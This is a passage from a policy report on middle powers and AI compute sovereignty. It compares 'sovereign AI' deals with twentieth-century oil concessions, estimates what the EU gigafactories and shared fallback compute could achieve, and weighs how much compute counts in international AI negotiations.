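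Governments also depend on the companies for information. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that frontier developers hold most of the knowledge about their models' strengths and weaknesses. A government can order a developer to make a model safe, but without its own experts it will have to take the developer's word that the order was met. This is a reason for governments to hire people who can test models, more than a reason to build data centres.

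### What happened to countries that owned oil

There is a longer record of what governments gain when foreign companies run a valuable industry in their country in the case of oil. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the "sovereign AI" that Nvidia and the cloud companies now sell to governments with twentieth-century oil concessions, which gave American and British companies exclusive rights to drill in the Middle East.

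The companies called these arrangements partnerships and promised modernisation, much as Nvidia does now. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company answered disputes over profits with complicated royalty formulas, which made the disputes technical and kept other demands from being considered. Contracts in the 1970s gave the producing countries more formal ownership and control. But a country that couldn't scrutinise what the companies were doing might still have only "token authority" over them, according to a history that Yew and colleagues quote.

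State ownership of oil eventually brought control, but only under certain conditions. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, but the British company withdrew its staff and threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, while other companies pumped more in neighbouring countries. Daniel Yergin's history *The Prize* (1990) reports that Iranian output fell from 666,000 barrels a day in 1950 to 20,000 in 1952. In 1953 Britain and the United States helped overthrow Iran's government, and foreign companies returned the next year.

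By 1973 the United States had no spare capacity left to produce oil. Arab producers cut supplies together, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Saudi Arabia then bought Aramco, the American company that ran its oil fields, in stages. The government had finished paying for the company by 1980, and kept many of the foreign experts.

Iran in 1951 was like a host state whose developers can rent chips elsewhere. In 1973, buyers had no other suppliers to turn to, the host states acted together, and at least some of them had people who could run the industry. Two episodes can't prove a general rule, but they fit what happened with audits and data centres in the earlier example.

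Compute should give a host country less control than oil did. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that oil companies had to go where the oil was, whereas AI companies bring the resource with them. A data centre is more like a refinery than an oil field in this respect. An oil field can also produce for decades after a government takes it over, while accelerators age and the country has to buy replacements from the same few suppliers.

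### Europe's gigafactories

The oil producers of 1973 got what they wanted by acting together, and many people now recommend the same to countries that can't match the United States or China in AI. The EU has the largest such plan. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres. Governments are to pay up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the Commission spoke of €20 billion for the gigafactories in February 2025, so the public commitment has shrunk. Five American companies may invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, about twenty times the gigafactories' entire budget.

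The Commission has described a gigafactory as having around 100,000 advanced AI chips. The first should open around the middle of 2028. If every chip did ten times as much arithmetic as an H100, which is generous, seven sites would equal 7 million H100s. By the earlier estimate, the world had the equivalent of roughly 44 million H100s in July 2026, and at 3.3-fold growth a year it would have about 480 million two years later. The gigafactories would then hold about 1.5% of the world's total.

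At the end of November 2026 the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed a much larger goal, 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026). Suppose that Europe has 5% of AI compute now. To reach 15% in four years, it would have to triple its share of a total that is itself growing:

3 × 3.3^4 ≈ 356

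Europe would need more than 350 times as much AI compute as it has today. If growth in the world's AI compute slowed to a doubling each year, Europe would still need 48 times as much.

A small share of the world's compute can be enough to build a good model. A single site with 100,000 H100s, running at 40% of full speed, could match the estimated training compute of GPT-5 in 19 days. But the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a model as advanced for its time in August 2028, three years after GPT-5, would take 125 times as much compute. One gigafactory with the generous chips would need about eight months to train it, and all seven would need 34 days if they could work as one machine. Joint use could therefore determine whether the model is still current when training ends.

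According to Brookings, however, EU members compete over where the compute will be located, which company will lead and who will pay. If seven countries have one gigafactory each, they could easily all end up with outdated models.

Europe could get to 15% much faster by inviting American companies to build there. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that countries host secure data centres for frontier developers in return for guaranteed access to their models. It thinks this would also strengthen the developers against their own government. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, calls the general approach a recipe for further capture, because Europe would be offering permits, cheap energy and tax breaks to companies it already depends on too much.

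Caffarra's objection is the stronger one if the guarantee comes only from the company, because Anthropic couldn't have kept such a promise in June. But if a developer had, say, a fifth of its compute in Europe, cutting off Europeans would put that fifth at risk, so the developer would have good reason to lobby Washington against a cutoff. Hosting on that scale might protect Europe's access somewhat, but it wouldn't give Europe the control over "essential technologies" that members of the European Parliament hope for from the Cloud and AI Development Act (Euronews, *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers*, 2026).

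### How much compute is enough to share

Few people think that complete independence is possible. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that it isn't, but adds that countries don't therefore have to depend on the United States or China. *Programmable Sovereignty*, from the Portulans Institute in Washington, tries to define how much hardware is enough. It recommends a small shared pool that should be able to run critical services during a disruption and let governments go on testing models. It compares the pool to a spare wheel, which doesn't end a driver's dependence on the garage but lets the driver get there and negotiate the price.

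The paper also rates seven economies on their ability to govern AI and to build it. It rates the EU as a leader on five of seven means of governing, such as testing and market rules, but weak on nine of the eleven layers of production. Taiwan is rated as a leader in making chips but minimal on every means of governing. The ratings are qualitative judgements, but the pattern is plausible, and it is the paper's main argument for such economies to work together.

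The amount of fallback compute needed depends on what it has to run. Scaled up from a country of 10 million to the EU's 450 million people, the earlier estimate comes to about 200,000 chips for a fallback chatbot service and nearly 10 million if people relied on agents to the same extent. The seven gigafactories, with 700,000 chips, could easily run the chatbot service but only about 7% of the agents. Faster chips would help, but people will also find more for agents to do. Other customers would also be using the chips when an emergency came, so governments would have to agree in advance who could take them over.

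Pooling chips saves less than it seems to, because a supplier may cut off every member at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that four countries each need 10,000 chips to keep essential services running when a supplier cuts them off. A shared stock of 10,000 is enough if only one country is ever cut off at a time, but they need 40,000 if all four are cut off at once, as every foreign country was in June 2026. In that case, they can still save money by buying and running the machines together, but sharing doesn't reduce the number of chips they need.

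*Programmable Sovereignty* also leaves open how a coalition would get its members to share compute. A member that has built enough of its own has a reason to keep it at home while still benefiting from the coalition's combined market. And because the hardware has to be in some member's territory, that member could refuse to share it in a crisis.

The best existing example of governments sharing compute is EuroHPC, through which the EU, its member states and companies buy supercomputers together. Its machines include LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany, and the members negotiate rules for who may use them. EuroHPC shows that European governments can share expensive machines in normal times, but they haven't had to do so in an emergency.

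### Airbus or Gaia-X

Brookings wants Europe, Japan, South Korea and other "middle powers" to cooperate more closely without copying the American AI industry. It suggests that they concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways. They have engineering companies and operating data in these fields, and buyers may care more about who controls the system than about its price.

Japan's Noetra project is the proposed starting point. It has 44 investors, and companies such as Sony and Honda take part in its research on models for robots and industry. Noetra also illustrates the difficulty, because its planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs. This will give the American government leverage over a project meant to make Japan less dependent.

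Brookings contrasts two earlier European attempts at cooperation. Airbus had one company responsible for delivering aircraft, its own money and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, which was supposed to give Europe a shared cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one organisation had to deliver. After years of work, it had produced no rival to the American cloud companies. *Programmable Sovereignty* also uses Airbus as a model, but warns that its success was not typical.

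The money for an AI version of Airbus isn't available yet. Brookings thinks even its limited plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national funds can plausibly provide tens of billions. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment has a more ambitious plan, in which allied democracies would build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, according to an interview introduced by Reed. That would be $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies may spend in 2026. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues, more optimistically, that existing and planned compute in such countries would probably be enough if they coordinated it.

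Brookings puts most of its hope in existing public spending. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 200 times the public money for the gigafactories. If they committed part of that in advance to suppliers from member countries, the suppliers could borrow against the orders. This power comes from being a large customer and doesn't require any compute, though it may help pay for some.

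The United States would probably resist. It could attach new conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its military alliances to discourage members. The group could stockpile chips and make its software easy to move between suppliers. The group could also threaten to withhold the memory chips and lithography machines that American companies need. Brookings advises against treating these as weapons because that would invite the confrontation the group wants to avoid.

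### When owning compute pays

How much a middle power should spend on hardware depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment set out four scenarios, based on how fast the best models improve and how far ahead they are of open or cheap alternatives (which they call the "frontier premium"). The last column below is this report's judgement, not Carnegie's, and is based on the evidence on chips and open models.

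| Carnegie's scenario | Progress | Lead of the best models | What a middle power gains from its own compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | A weak fallback, unless it can build a frontier model with others |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Time to catch up, and chips that stay useful for longer |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | A great deal, because it can run nearly the best models itself |
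| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Some security, though renting may be cheaper |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, developers learn to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips and restricts the best models for security reasons. Another country that owns data centres can run only much weaker models on them, and its chips quickly fall behind. Carnegie therefore advises looking for a chokepoint instead.

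Having compute helps a country most when good models are free and everyone needs to run them. In Transform or Die, a country with enough chips can download a nearly current model and use it throughout its economy, while a country without chips has to rent someone else's machines to run the same model.

Owning compute protects a country best when developers can train good models with modest amounts of it, but the country then has little influence over AI built abroad. Developers can train their models in many places, and few will accept a demanding audit to use one country's machines.

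The present is somewhere between the two fast scenarios, since the best models are improving quickly and open ones follow some months behind. A government that can't tell which scenario it will face could reasonably buy enough hardware to run essential services and postpone the decision about frontier training. But postponing is risky if progress is fast, because a large data centre takes years to plan and connect.

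RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that middle powers may fall further behind, while the leading powers may still depend on other countries for materials and struggle to get their own economies to adopt AI. If that is right, owning more compute will benefit the United States more slowly than one would expect from its current lead.

### Compute in international negotiations

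Nobody seems to have published a study that separates the effect of compute on a country's say in international AI talks from the effects of its other sources of influence. Cai and Guan write that those with compute, capital and models have a "structural advantage" in making rules, but they don't test this. It would be hard to test with the United States, which has all three as well as the world's strongest armed forces.

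The record of international meetings gives little support to the idea that computing power amounts to political power in AI governance. Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted the main AI summits since 2023, and none of them has a large share of the world's compute. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which has about 72% of the world's compute, voted against the appointment along with Paraguay but couldn't stop it.

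But a seat at a UN meeting may not give a country much influence. Cai and Guan argue that developing countries have the strongest voice in bodies whose decisions aren't binding, such as the General Assembly, and the weakest where technical standards and export controls are set. A country doesn't need large data centres to take part in setting either. To influence technical standards, it needs engineers who can attend the meetings and draft proposals. To join a group that controls chip exports, it helps to make something the group wants to control.

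Hardware's influence is more likely to show in the rival groups that Washington and Beijing have set up. By September 2026, the American-led Pax Silica had 24 signatories, and China had launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both. Reuters reported in August that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling countries that they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations, but couldn't establish whether the department would send it. If it did, countries that want American chips would have a strong reason to comply. That would again reflect a supplier's power to withhold chips, and it doesn't show that a country hosting imported chips would gain any influence.

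A country also doesn't need to be strong in AI to join the most exclusive meetings. On the day of Trump's speech, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen. Russia is under an American chip embargo and has no leading AI developer, so it was surely there more because of its nuclear weapons than its AI chips. The three agreed on nothing significant, according to Gideon Rachman in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026).

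Compute probably matters more for blocking an agreement than for getting one. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the disagreement between the United States and China, the two largest holders of compute. If every other country signed a treaty to limit frontier training, it would cover the 18% of the world's AI compute in their territory. American companies run perhaps 56% of that, if the shares that Richardson and colleagues found for investment also hold for chips. That would leave only about 8% of the world's AI compute in the signatories' territory and not run by American companies. If China joined with its 10%, the figure would still be under a fifth. The United States can therefore prevent such a treaty from working by staying out of it.
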